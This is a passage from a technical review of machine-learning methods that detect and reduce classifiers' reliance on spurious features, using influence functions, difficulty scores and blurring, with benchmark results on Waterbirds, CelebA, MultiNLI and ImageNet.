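| | 50% | 58.7% | 71.8% |

The modified score usually does better, but plain self-influence does 25 points better on the corrupted photographs with the fewest minority examples. Jung and colleagues do not explain this exception, so someone with a new dataset can't be sure which version will work better.

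Repeating the selection and keeping only the images chosen every time raises precision but loses some minority examples. The same set of photographs has about 225 minority images among 45,000. A single run selects 1,000 images, of which 13% (about 133) belong to the minority. Three runs have 202 images in common, of which 46% (about 92) belong to the minority.

On Waterbirds, 64% of the final selection were minority images, and fine-tuning raised worst-group accuracy from 68.7% to 87.6%. The gain was much smaller on a set of portraits in which nearly all young people are women and nearly all old people are men. There, 66% of the selection were minority images, but accuracy on the minority groups rose only from 53.5% to 56.0%. Selecting mostly minority images therefore doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will help much. The gain may have been small here because the set contains only about 100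 minority examples.

The inverse Hessian does not seem to be essential. In another test on Waterbirds, Jung and colleagues started from a network that a different debiasing method had trained to a worst-group accuracy of 74.7%. Fine-tuning on examples selected by self-influence raised this to 89.7%, and replacing the influence function with TracIn, which uses no curvature, raised it to 90.4%. However, using one approximation of the inverse Hessian lowered it from 74.7% to 71.1%.

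Most examples with high self-influence need more weight. Deleting them would usually increase reliance on the spurious feature, as removing the minority example C did in the model with three training examples. But examples that cause the reliance can also have high self-influence. In the same model, the unrecognisable bird B causes the reliance and has a higher estimated self-influence than C, so giving more weight to the examples with the highest self-influence would make the reliance worse.

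### Mislabeled examples also score high

Koh and Liang used self-influence to find mislabeled examples, which an investigator would normally correct or remove. She would want to keep minority examples, so she has to distinguish them from mislabeled ones.

Jung and colleagues argue that mislabeled images differ in their core features from correctly labeled images with unusual backgrounds. A gull in a forest still looks like other gulls, so its self-influence should fall as the network learns to recognise birds. A landbird labeled "waterbird" contradicts what the network learns about birds, so its self-influence should stay high. But their method computes self-influence early in training, before this difference has had much time to develop, so it may also select mislabeled images and then fine-tune the model on them.

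None of their experiments deliberately combines wrong labels with minority examples, so they don't show how often this happens. The problem is hard to see in Waterbirds because the precision calculation counts a mislabeled landbird in a forest as a correctly detected waterbird on land.

One test that follows from this argument is to compute self-influence early and late in training. Examples whose scores fall sharply would probably belong to the minority, and those whose scores stay high would be candidates for relabeling. The test could fail if the network never learns the core feature well, or if it trains long enough to memorise the wrong labels.

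### A hidden group in the matrix of influences

Self-influence compares each training example only with itself. The label-free variant of D3M, which the preprint calls Auto-D3M, uses the influence of every training example on every validation example. It assumes that the model's predictions on the hidden group depend on different training examples from its other predictions. It has four steps, which it applies to each class separately:

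1. Use TRAK to compute the influence of all training examples on each validation example, and stack the resulting lists of scores as the rows of a matrix.
2. Find the matrix's top principal component, which is the direction in which the rows vary most.
3. Measure how far each row extends in this direction, and split the validation examples into two groups at a threshold. The threshold puts 35% of the class's examples into the group on which the model does worse.
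4. Run ordinary D3M with these two groups in place of the group labels.

The three-example model shows why this can work. Its output is w₁ times an image's core value plus w₂ times its spurious value, so an image's influence scores combine the estimated changes in the two weights in the same proportions. If many validation images have the same core value, and half are on water and half on land, their scores differ only by multiples of the changes in w₂, which are +0.035 for A, −0.188 for B and +0.090 for C. The principal component therefore points in the direction of these three numbers. The influence contrast has the same direction, so the investigator can find that direction without knowing which images show water.

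If the core values vary much more than the backgrounds, the main direction will instead separate easy birds from hard ones. The balanced Waterbirds validation set makes this less likely. If water counts as +1 and land as −1, the variance of the background within a class is 1 in a balanced set, but only 0.19 when 95% of the images have the same background. The threshold also suits a balanced set better. If only 5% of a class were minority examples, a group with 35% of the class would have at least six majority examples for every minority one.

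The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent:

| Dataset | Ordinary training | D3M without group labels | D3M with validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-Age | 56.7 | 76.0 | 75.6 |
| CelebA-Blond | 45.9 | 83.8 | 90.0 |
| Waterbirds | 57.9 | 81.0 | 87.2 |
| MultiNLI | 67.2 | 75.0 | 76.0 |

For MultiNLI, the researchers looked through the components and chose one that separated sentence pairs with negation from those without it, instead of using the top component. Choosing a component this way requires knowing the spurious feature, so the MultiNLI result shows what the method can do for someone who already suspects the negation words.

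The preprint also describes a test on ImageNet, which has no group labels. The researchers looked at the most extreme images along the top component for several classes and found recognisable patterns, such as tench (a kind of fish) with and without a person holding them, and cooked and uncooked cauliflower. They then sorted the test images by hand to measure worst-group accuracy. These are the results in percent:

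| Class | Ordinary training | Automatic groups | Groups sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | 22.6 | 39.3 | 52.4 |
| Tench | 78.1 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Cauliflower | 63.6 | 79.4 | 79.6 |
| Strawberry | 35.6 | 50.5 | 51.9 |

The automatic groups did nearly as well as the manual ones for cauliflower and strawberries, but much worse for red wolves and tench. Each class has only 50 test images, so a few images can change these numbers considerably. The pictures at the two ends of the component may be the more useful result, because they can show an investigator a feature she had not suspected, and she can then check the model's reliance on it directly.

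### Detection without influence scores

Simpler signals can also separate minority examples from the rest. Just Train Twice uses the mistakes a network makes early in training, and SPARE clusters a network's outputs after one or two epochs. Kumar (2026) notes in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that both methods depend on choosing the right epoch, and that researchers usually choose it with group-labelled validation data.

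Kumar's own method works on a fully trained network. It blurs each training image, checks whether the predicted class changes, and flags the image if it does. These are the results on Waterbirds:

| Group | Training images | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 7.3% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 70.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 69.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 3.5% |

The method flags 462 images, of which only 169 belong to the minority groups. Kumar then splits each class into flagged and unflagged images and trains a new network, sampling equally often from the four resulting sets. Although most flagged images are false positives, waterbirds on land make up about 13% of the images drawn, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy rises from 57.3% to 80.8%, and the same procedure with true group labels reaches 85.8%.

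Kumar's explanation is that the network fits most images with a shared rule that survives blurring, but memorises minority images using details that blurring removes. A simpler explanation, which doesn't require memorisation, is that blurring hides the bird's details but leaves the background colours. The network then has to rely on the background, which gives the wrong answer only for minority images. If this simpler explanation is right, the method could fail when the spurious feature is a small text tag on an X-ray, because blurring might erase the tag and leave the larger anatomy visible.

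The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, to remove fine detail while keeping coarse structure and color. This choice does not use group labels, but it suits a dataset whose spurious feature is a broad background. Kumar did not test other blur sizes, and the evidence comes from one dataset and one random seed.

A single score can also make an ordinary bird on an unusual background look harder than an unusual bird on an ordinary background. To address this, Fazla and Hashemi train one network to learn the spurious feature by repeatedly giving more weight to the examples with the lowest loss. They then freeze it and train a second network to predict what the first one leaves unexplained. They score each example by its average loss over training, which they use as a fast substitute for a measure of memorisation. The loss in the first network gives a spurious-feature score, and the loss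 in the second gives a core-feature score.

To choose a subset of the training data, they cluster the examples by their losses in the first network. They start with the high-loss cluster, which should contain most of the minority examples, and fill the remaining places from the other cluster. For larger subsets, they choose examples with easy core features. For smaller ones, they draw from the whole range of difficulty to keep the images varied.

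On Waterbirds, training on the selected 10% of the images gives a worst-group accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 81.2% for training on all the images with the classes balanced. Training on a random set of the same size, with the groups balanced using group labels, gives 92.7%. Most of the gain on Waterbirds could therefore come from finding the minority examples. On colored digits, however, the selected images give 83.4% and the balanced random set gives 71.7%, although the random set's result varies widely between seeds.

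For text, a language model can propose the spurious features. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) gives a language model training texts without their class labels and has it suggest surface patterns as short computer tests, such as whether a text contains a certain word. It keeps patterns that are associated with a class in two separate parts of the data. It also edits the pattern out of a text while preserving the meaning, and measures whether the classifier's prediction changes. The remaining patterns define the groups for retraining the last layer. On CivilComments, this matched the 70.1% worst-group accuracy that the same retraining method gets with human group labels.

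Unlike self-influence and the principal component, the editing step measures reliance. In models trained on MultiNLI, it confirmed that BERT relied on nine of ten candidate patterns, but RoBERTa on only six. A word's association with a class in the training data was therefore not enough to show that a model had learned to use that association. The method can find only patterns that the language model proposes, but it gives a readable description of each one.

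### Whether difficulty scores help or harm

Self-influence is related to other scores that measure how hard a training example is. One of them, EL2N, measures the distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. For two classes, it equals √2·p, where p is the probability assigned to the wrong class, so it includes the error term of self-influence but not the term for unusual features.

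In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five such scores on ten datasets with known spurious features. EL2N and the model's prediction uncertainty identified minority examples clearly better than chance on all five datasets whose detection results appear in the main text. Scores based only on distances in a network's feature space did little better than chance on the more realistic datasets. On a set of car photographs, one of these scores had an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for random ranking.

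Training on the hardest examples did not always help the worst group. The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, for networks trained on 40% of the data:

| Dataset | Random selection | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Balanced with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
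| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA-Blond | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Choosing the hardest examples did better than random selection on six of the ten datasets, equally well on one and worse on three. On CelebA-Blond, choosing the easiest examples gave more than twice the worst-group accuracy of choosing the hardest. An investigator without group labels would not know which of these cases applied to her data.

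The hardest examples also work badly in small selections, even though they include more of the minority. They beat random selection only when the selection exceeded about 10% of the training set on Waterbirds, and about 40% on MetaShift and CivilComments. Dharmasiri and colleagues then used group labels to give every selection the same number of examples from each group. Choosing the hardest examples within each group still gave worst-group accuracy equal to or lower than choosing at random, so worst-group accuracy depends on more than the number of minority examples.

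High difficulty scores also pick out mislabeled images and images too unusual to teach the network much. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved some of the smallest selections. The same concern applies to any method that finds minority examples by their difficulty, including early self-influence. It is smaller for Jung and colleagues because their fine-tuning starts from a trained network and still uses the rest of the data. Even so, their method lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 73.6% on a version of the corrupted photographs with no spurious correlation. Selecting 2,000 examples per class instead of 100 avoided the loss, but someone without group labels would not know that the larger number was better.

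### Group labels used for tuning

Yang, Zhang and colleagues observed that many methods presented as working without group labels still need them to choose settings. In the D3M comparison, for example, Just Train Twice stops training at the epoch with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set. The literature is inconsistent about which methods do this. Learning from Failure gives more weight to the mistakes of a deliberately biased network. Jung and colleagues list it as using no information about the bias, but Fazla and Hashemi mark it as using group labels for validation.

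The four label-free methods with results on Waterbirds use less group information than this, though their claims are not equally well supported:

- **Early self-influence.** Jung and colleagues use the last epoch of training for their results and the same number of epochs, selection size and weight for the other examples on every dataset. They base the five epochs on earlier research about when networks settle into a direction, but give no reason for the other two values. In one test, results changed little between 3 and 11 epochs, so a lucky choice of epoch is unlikely to explain the gain.
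- **D3M without group labels.** The preprint states that the researchers used no group labels to choose settings or models for retraining. The exception is the component for MultiNLI, which they chose by looking for the known feature. They do not justify the 35% threshold.
- **Blurring.** Kumar uses group labels only for evaluation and for the comparison with true groups. The size of the blur suits a spurious feature that covers much of the image.
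- **Two-stage selection.** Fazla and Hashemi list their method as using no group labels for training or validation. It has more settings than the others, including the length of both training stages and the size at which the selection rule changes, so more choices have to be made without group labels for the claim to hold.

The next table compares each method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with that of the closest counterpart in the same study that uses group labels. For D3M and blurring, the counterpart is the same method with group labels, and for two-stage selection it is a balanced random selection of the same size. The last column is each method's gain over ordinary training divided by its counterpart's gain.

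| Method | Ordinary training | Without group labels | With group labels | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early self-influence | 68.7% | 87.6% | – | – |
| D3M without group labels | 57.9% | 81.0% | 87.2% | 79% |
| Blurring | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% | 82% |
| Two-stage selection | 81.2% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 93% |

The final accuracies can't be used to rank the methods, because the accuracy of ordinary training already ranges from 57% to 81% across the studies. The shares are easier to compare, though they also depend on which labeled method is the reference. If the reference were DFR's last-layer retraining (89.0%), D3M's share would be 74%. Based on the shares, hidden tuning does not seem necessary to get most of the benefit of group labels on Waterbirds. But the researchers already knew the spurious features in the benchmarks they used to develop and test these methods, so even settings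 they never formally tuned may suit those benchmarks better than new data.

If an investigator has group labels for a validation set, it is better to use them directly than only to tune a label-free method. In the D3M comparison on Waterbirds, D3M and DFR use the labels directly and do more than 20 percentage points better than Just Train Twice, which uses the same labels only for tuning.

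## Features that are rare, faint or unsuspected

Waterbirds is an easy test for methods that work without group labels, because its spurious feature is in every image, fills most of the picture and was known to researchers in advance. In other data, a spurious feature may occur in only a few training examples or change only a few pixels, and there may be no reason to suspect it. We call the training examples that have the feature its carriers.

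### How few carriers are enough

Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri tested how many training images must contain a spurious feature for a network to learn it. They used two sets of 60,000 small grayscale images, one of digits and one of clothing, and the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. They added a fixed pattern to a few randomly chosen training images of a target class, then trained a network on the altered set. The patterns ranged from a few pixels to random noise over the whole image.

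Their spurious score is the share of test images for which adding the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 0.1. With the strongest noise pattern, three training images containing it raised the score significantly in all six combinations of dataset and target class. They also report that a single such image can have a significant effect.

Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed. For example, it stayed between 97.6% and 98.3% for all the digit networks. An investigator who checked only test accuracy would therefore not notice the problem.

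A rise of 0.1 in a probability often leaves the predicted class unchanged, and it took more training images with the pattern to cause mistakes. Yang and colleagues added the pattern to test images from other classes. With around 10 to 100 such training images, the networks lost more accuracy on this test than networks that had never seen the pattern. The strongest noise lowered accuracy even for networks that had never seen it, so only the additional drop is a sign of reliance.

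They repeated the test with natural features, using NICO++, a collection of photographs sorted by context, such as grass or dim light. They gave one class a few training photographs in a particular context and counted how many test photographs of other classes the network then assigned to that class. Ten such training photographs, less than 0.02% of the training set, had a significant effect in five of nine trials. In the trials with grass and dim light, 100 always had a significant effect. Networks can therefore learn natural features from very few examples too, though less reliably than strong artificial noise.

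A linear regression shows why so few can be enough. For a very rare feature, the equations of Yang and colleagues give a reliance of about

p·a²·u / (v + λ),

where p is the share of training examples that are carriers and a is the strength of the feature. The number u is the part of the carriers' labels that the core features leave unexplained, v is how much the inputs vary in the feature's direction for other reasons, and λ is the penalty on large weights. If the feature is strong and v and λ are small, reliance rises steeply with the first few carriers and then levels off.

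The formula also suggests two remedies, strengthening the weight penalty and increasing v by adding random noise to the inputs. Both reduced the spurious score in neural networks with little loss of accuracy, but neither removed the reliance completely. An investigator can use them without knowing what the feature is.

### Why influence-based deletion failed

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the reliance from the trained networks. They gave two deletion methods the exact list of carriers, between 3 and 100 images with the strongest noise pattern. One method continued training without the carriers for another 70 epochs, the length of the original training. The other used a group influence function to estimate the parameters of a network trained without the carriers. On all three datasets, both methods left the spurious score about as high as before.

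The two shortcuts did not reproduce the effect of training a new network without the carriers. Both methods had the list of carriers, so the failure was not in finding them. Removing the carriers can still be useful, because a new network trained without them would never be exposed to the pattern.

A simple linear model illustrates how the influence estimate can fail. Suppose a feature has the value a in a share p of n training examples and zero in the rest. If w is the feature's weight, adding the feature to an input changes the output by a·w, which is the model's reliance on it. The training loss is half the sum of squared errors plus a penalty of (n·d/2)·w².

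Assume also that the feature's direction is independent of the core features, so the Hessian has no off-diagonal entries that link them. The curvature for w is then n(a²p + d). If r is a carrier's error, the output minus the label, its gradient with respect to w is a·r. Removing the carrier therefore changes w by an estimated a·r/(n(a²p + d)), and changes the reliance by

a²·r / (n(a²p + d)).

If three carriers have a = 1, n·d = 0.1, and the core features leave 1 unit of each carrier's label unexplained, training sets w to 3/3.1, or 0.968. Each carrier then has an error of −0.032 and an influence score of −0.0104, and the three scores add up to −0.031. Retraining without the three carriers would lower the reliance by 0.968, to zero. The influence estimate predicts only 3% of this change.

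The estimate is so small because the model already fits the carriers almost perfectly. The three carriers also supply nearly all of the curvature in the feature's direction, and the formula keeps this curvature even though removing the carriers would remove it. Koh, Ang and colleagues' correction for identical copies, which divides the summed score by 1 − m·h, gives the exact answer here. With m = 3 carriers and a leverage h of 0.323, the divisor is 0.032.

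Continued training fails in this model for a different reason. The remaining examples lack the feature, so their errors do not depend on w, and only the weak penalty reduces w. With 50,000 examples and core values of about 1, a suitable step size is around 1/50,000. Each step then lowers w by about two millionths of its value, so w would keep 98% of its value after 10,000 steps.

This explanation probably covers only part of what happened in the networks. Deep networks are not linear, and continued training could have changed their response to the pattern because other images also use the pixels that the noise covers. Still, the explanation suggests that scores far too small for editing the model can be useful for selecting images. In the linear model, all three carriers have negative scores and every other example has a score of zero. An investigator could therefore find the carriers, remove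 them and train a new model, provided that errors in the estimated scores are smaller than the scores.

### What damping does to a faint feature

Faint features are usually harder for a network to learn. Yang and colleagues measured how much each of their seven patterns changed an image's pixel values. The correlation between the size of this change and the average spurious score was 0.91 for digits, 0.84 for clothing and 0.98 for CIFAR-10. The convolutional networks they trained on CIFAR-10 barely learned the small patterns.

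When a model does learn a faint feature, damping can make the examples behind it hard to find. In the linear model, damping adds to the curvature in the same way as the penalty, so d can stand for either. Without it, the estimated change in reliance is

r / (n·p),

which is the carrier's error divided by the number of carriers. The strength a cancels out because a faint feature produces a small gradient but also little curvature. Rarity makes each score larger, since fewer carriers share the effect.

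When d is much larger than a²p, the estimate becomes approximately

a²·r / (n·d).

A feature half as strong now has a quarter of the score, and rarity no longer makes up for it.

The effect of damping is worse if the query is an ordinary test loss instead of reliance. Suppose a test image and a training carrier both have the feature, and both have a core value of 1. If e is the model's error on the test image, the score is

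(e·r/n) · [1/(1 + d) + a²/(a²p + d)],

assuming that the squares of the core values average 1 over the training set. The first term in the brackets comes from the core feature and the second from the spurious one. The table gives their sizes for 50 carriers among 50,000 training examples, so p = 0.001:

| Damping d | Core term | Spurious term, strong feature (a = 1) | Spurious term, faint feature (a = 0.1) |
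|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 500 | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 9.9 | 0.10 |

A training example without the feature has only the core term, so at the highest damping, 0.1, an example with the faint feature scores only 11% more than one without it that has the same core value and error. Ordinary differences in the errors would hide this gap. A damping of 0.1 is not extreme, since it is a tenth of the curvature in the core direction, and Grosse, Bae and colleagues set their damping to a tenth of each layer's average curvature.

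The influence contrast removes the core term, so in this model training examples without the spurious feature score zero, and even a small score identifies an example that has it. An investigator who doesn't know the feature can't compute the contrast, but can try several levels of damping and check whether the top-ranked examples change.

All of these scores are proportional to r, so they shrink as the model fits the carriers. By the end of a long training run, a carrier that caused much of the reliance may have almost no error left, which is another reason to try an earlier checkpoint.

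### Carriers with hard core features

Mulchandani and Kim studied which of the training examples containing a spurious feature cause the model to rely on it. They ranked training examples by difficulty using EL2N scores, which measure the network's error on each example early in training. EL2N is not an influence function, because it has no query and uses neither gradients nor a Hessian. It does not show whether an example has the spurious feature or how removing the example would change the model.

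For their main experiment, they first trained a network on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and recorded the difficulty of each image. They then drew a vertical line through the middle of either the 100 easiest or the 100 hardest images of one class (2% of the class and 0.2% of the training set) and trained a new network. To measure reliance on the line, they added it to test images of another class and counted how many the new network assigned to the first class.

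When the line was on the easiest images, the network misclassified almost none of the test images by the end of training. It relied on the line early on but stopped as it learned the objects themselves. When the line was on the hardest images, the network misclassified almost all of the test images, and its reliance on the line stayed the same or grew in the second half of training. Lines of three sizes gave the same general result. When Mulchandani and Kim repeated the test with groups of 100 images from across the range of difficulty, reliance rose faster and faster toward the hardest groups.

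They found a similar difference in text. From MultiNLI, they removed all sentence pairs with negation words, which left 191,504 training pairs. They then added "never" to the end of 100 pairs labeled as contradictions, and to test pairs from the other two classes. The table gives worst-group accuracy on those test pairs:

| Training pairs with "never" | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 67.42% |
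| The 100 easiest contradictions | 55.22% |
| The 100 hardest contradictions | 1.04% |

Carriers with easy core features seem to contribute to the reliance, though much less than those with hard ones. Mulchandani and Kim conclude that the easy carriers do not contribute, but in this test they seem to have lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points.

The model with three training examples behaves similarly, since its reliance comes from the unrecognisable bird on a lake rather than the clearly visible gull over the ocean. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images may also be mislabeled. If so, the object contradicts the label, and the line is the network's most useful clue.

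### Pruning without knowing the feature

If hard examples that carry the spurious feature cause most of the reliance, an investigator might only need to remove the hardest examples of every class. Mulchandani and Kim tested this on a model trained to tell men from women in CelebA portraits. The training set had 5,000 women without glasses and 5,000 men, half of whom wore glasses, and the model performed worst on women with glasses.

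They first used their knowledge of who wore glasses. Removing the hardest 10% of the men with glasses raised worst-group accuracy considerably. Removing up to 97% of them, starting with the easiest, did not help, so the last 75 men were enough to maintain the model's reliance on glasses.

The researchers then removed the same share of the hardest images from each class, without considering which ones showed glasses. Removing a small share was enough to improve accuracy on women with glasses. They also tested Hard ImageNet, a set of photographs with several spurious features per class. Its pictures of dog sleds and skis often share snow, people, trees and hills, and removing the hardest images reduced how often a network mistook dog sleds for skis. They did not tune any settings, which makes these results more relevant to someone who has no group labels.

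The method works here because the feature is so weak that it barely affects how hard an image is to learn. Images that carry it are therefore spread about evenly across the range of difficulty, and the hardest images include the carriers that matter most. A strong feature makes its carriers easy to learn, so the hardest images mostly lack it. Mulchandani and Kim show the difference with two versions of the line test, in which the line appeared on random images. With the stronger signal, 58.0% of the test images with the line were misclassified, and almost all the carriers were in the easier half of the training data. With the weaker signal, 13.8% were misclassified, and the carriers were spread evenly.

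In the standard version of MultiNLI, the easiest quarter of the training pairs contains almost half of the carriers, and the hardest quarter contains only 15%. On Waterbirds, the hardest examples include many of the minority examples, so removing them would increase reliance on the background. For these two datasets, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels to remove only hard examples in which the spurious feature matched the class. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% with ordinary training to 90.9% on Waterbirds, and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI. For Waterbirds they also made the two classes equal in size, which may account for some of the gain.

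An investigator who does not suspect a feature does not know whether it is strong or weak, so she can't tell whether to remove the hardest examples or give them more weight. The wrong choice can increase the model's reliance on the feature. An influence contrast could separate hard carriers from hard minority examples, because removing carriers lowers reliance and removing minority examples raises it, but she would have to know the feature first.

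### When nobody suspects the feature

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model can reveal a spurious feature to someone who isn't looking for it. Their datasets were hand X-rays for estimating bone age, X-rays of knees with arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class in each dataset. For example, they put the tag on every hand X-ray in the pre-puberty class.

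They called a model "spurious" if adding the feature made it assign more than 85% of other inputs to the class associated with the feature. If the figure was below 10% for all three features and every class, they called the model "normal". They then compared the two kinds of model in three ways:

- **Known feature:** on inputs with the feature, does the explanation of a spurious model point to the feature and nothing else?
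- **Unknown feature:** on ordinary inputs, do the explanations of spurious and normal models look alike? If they do, nothing would alert a user to the problem.
- **False alarm:** on inputs with the feature, do the explanations of normal and spurious models look alike? If they do, a user could mistake a normal model for a spurious one.

They first tested heat maps. The table shows how similar the maps were for hand X-rays, on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0 and identical images score 1. "Gradient" and "guided backpropagation" are two ways to compute the maps. A good method would score high in the "known" column and low in the other two.

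| Method | Feature | Known | Unknown | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Tag | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Gradient | Blur | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Guided backpropagation | Tag | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Guided backpropagation | Blur | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

The maps showed the tag but not the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Guided backpropagation showed the tag best, but its maps for ordinary X-rays looked much the same whether or not the model relied on the tag. The gradient maps' low scores in the "unknown" column mean that the maps differed between models, but an engineer who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison. Maps of normal models also tended to highlight a tag that the model didn't use. With the gradient method, their similarity to a map of the tag alone was 0.56, not far below the 0.65 for spurious models.

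The second type of explanation measured how sensitive a class is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when they were tested for directly, but not the blur. The scores for ordinary medical concepts, such as the wrist, did not reveal a problem. Adebayo and colleagues also tried to find concepts automatically by dividing images into segments, but this isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

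### Influence rankings in the same test

The third type of explanation ranked training images by their influence on the loss for a test image. Adebayo and colleagues doubted that influence functions would be accurate for a deep network, so they computed them on a simpler model. They collected each image's activations from all layers, reduced them to 1,000 numbers by random projection, and trained a multi-class logistic regression on them to imitate the network's outputs. The two models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87. For 150 test images, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.76 with those of TracIn.

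When a test image had the spurious feature, more of the top-ranked training images also had the feature if the model relied on it than if it didn't. This was true for all three features, including the blur. So a user could confirm a suspicion with the rankings if they chose a test image with the feature and noticed the feature in the training images.

This result has the same weakness as the earlier test with birds and dogs. If every X-ray in the pre-puberty class has the tag and no others do, a method could fill its ranking with tagged X-rays just because it is better at finding X-rays of the same class.

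Adebayo and colleagues compared spurious and normal models by the share of top-ranked training images that belong to the test image's own class. Researchers often treat a high share as a sign of a good explanation, but it was higher for spurious models. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a high share could give users false confidence in a faulty model. For ordinary test images, which represent the case where the user doesn't know the spurious feature, they found no significant difference between spurious and normal models. They also found no significant difference on the false-alarm measure.

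### The user study

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious features and did not tell the other. Participants saw heat maps, concept scores, influence rankings or only the model's predictions, and rated how likely they were to recommend the model on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

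| What participants saw | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The median with influence rankings was 3 in every case. Among participants who weren't told about spurious features, this was significantly lower than with predictions alone, but it was lower for normal and spurious models alike. The rankings seem to have made people more cautious in general without helping them recognise the faulty model.

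Only participants who saw concept scores and knew about possible spurious features rejected the faulty model. Medians on a five-point scale are a coarse measure, though. Among participants who were told about possible spurious features but saw only predictions, the faulty model got a higher median rating than the normal one. The study gives good reason to doubt that influence rankings help much in practice, but it can't rule out a small benefit.

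### Whether newer estimators would do better

EK-FAC, TRAK and other newer methods compute influence on the network itself, or on a much closer approximation than the linear stand-in. Like last-layer influence, the stand-in leaves out how the training images shaped the network's features. The newer methods could therefore rank training images better for an input that has the tag, but the results of Adebayo and colleagues do not show how much better.

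More accurate influence scores would not solve the problem of choosing a test input. In the linear model, an X-ray without the tag has a value of zero for the tag feature, so its loss does not depend on the feature's weight, w. Even a perfect influence score for that X-ray would contain no information about the model's reliance on the tag. The separation is less strict in a deep network, where images with and without tags share many parameters, but there is still no reason to expect tagged training images to rank highest for an untagged X-ray. By contrast, every photograph has a background, so any test image from Waterbirds can provide some evidence of the model's reliance on backgrounds.

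Methods that examine many inputs at once don't require choosing a single one. For example, the version of D3M without group labels looks for the main pattern in the influence scores of a whole validation set. It needs validation images both with and without the feature, and enough of them for the feature to stand out. If the training set has ten tagged X-rays and the validation set has none, this method is unlikely to find the tag. Self-influence needs no validation images, but it doesn't separate the rare images with the feature from mislabeled or unusual images, and it misses images with the feature that the model fits perfectly.

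Someone also has to recognise the feature in the images that the method selects. This is easier with a text tag than with a slight blur, and more accurate scores would not make the blur easier to see. An engineer without a specific suspicion can still test common artefacts one at a time, by adding a tag, a border or some blur to ordinary images and measuring how the model's outputs change. These tests don't need influence scores, and if one shows that the model relies on a feature, the engineer can use that feature for the influence contrast.
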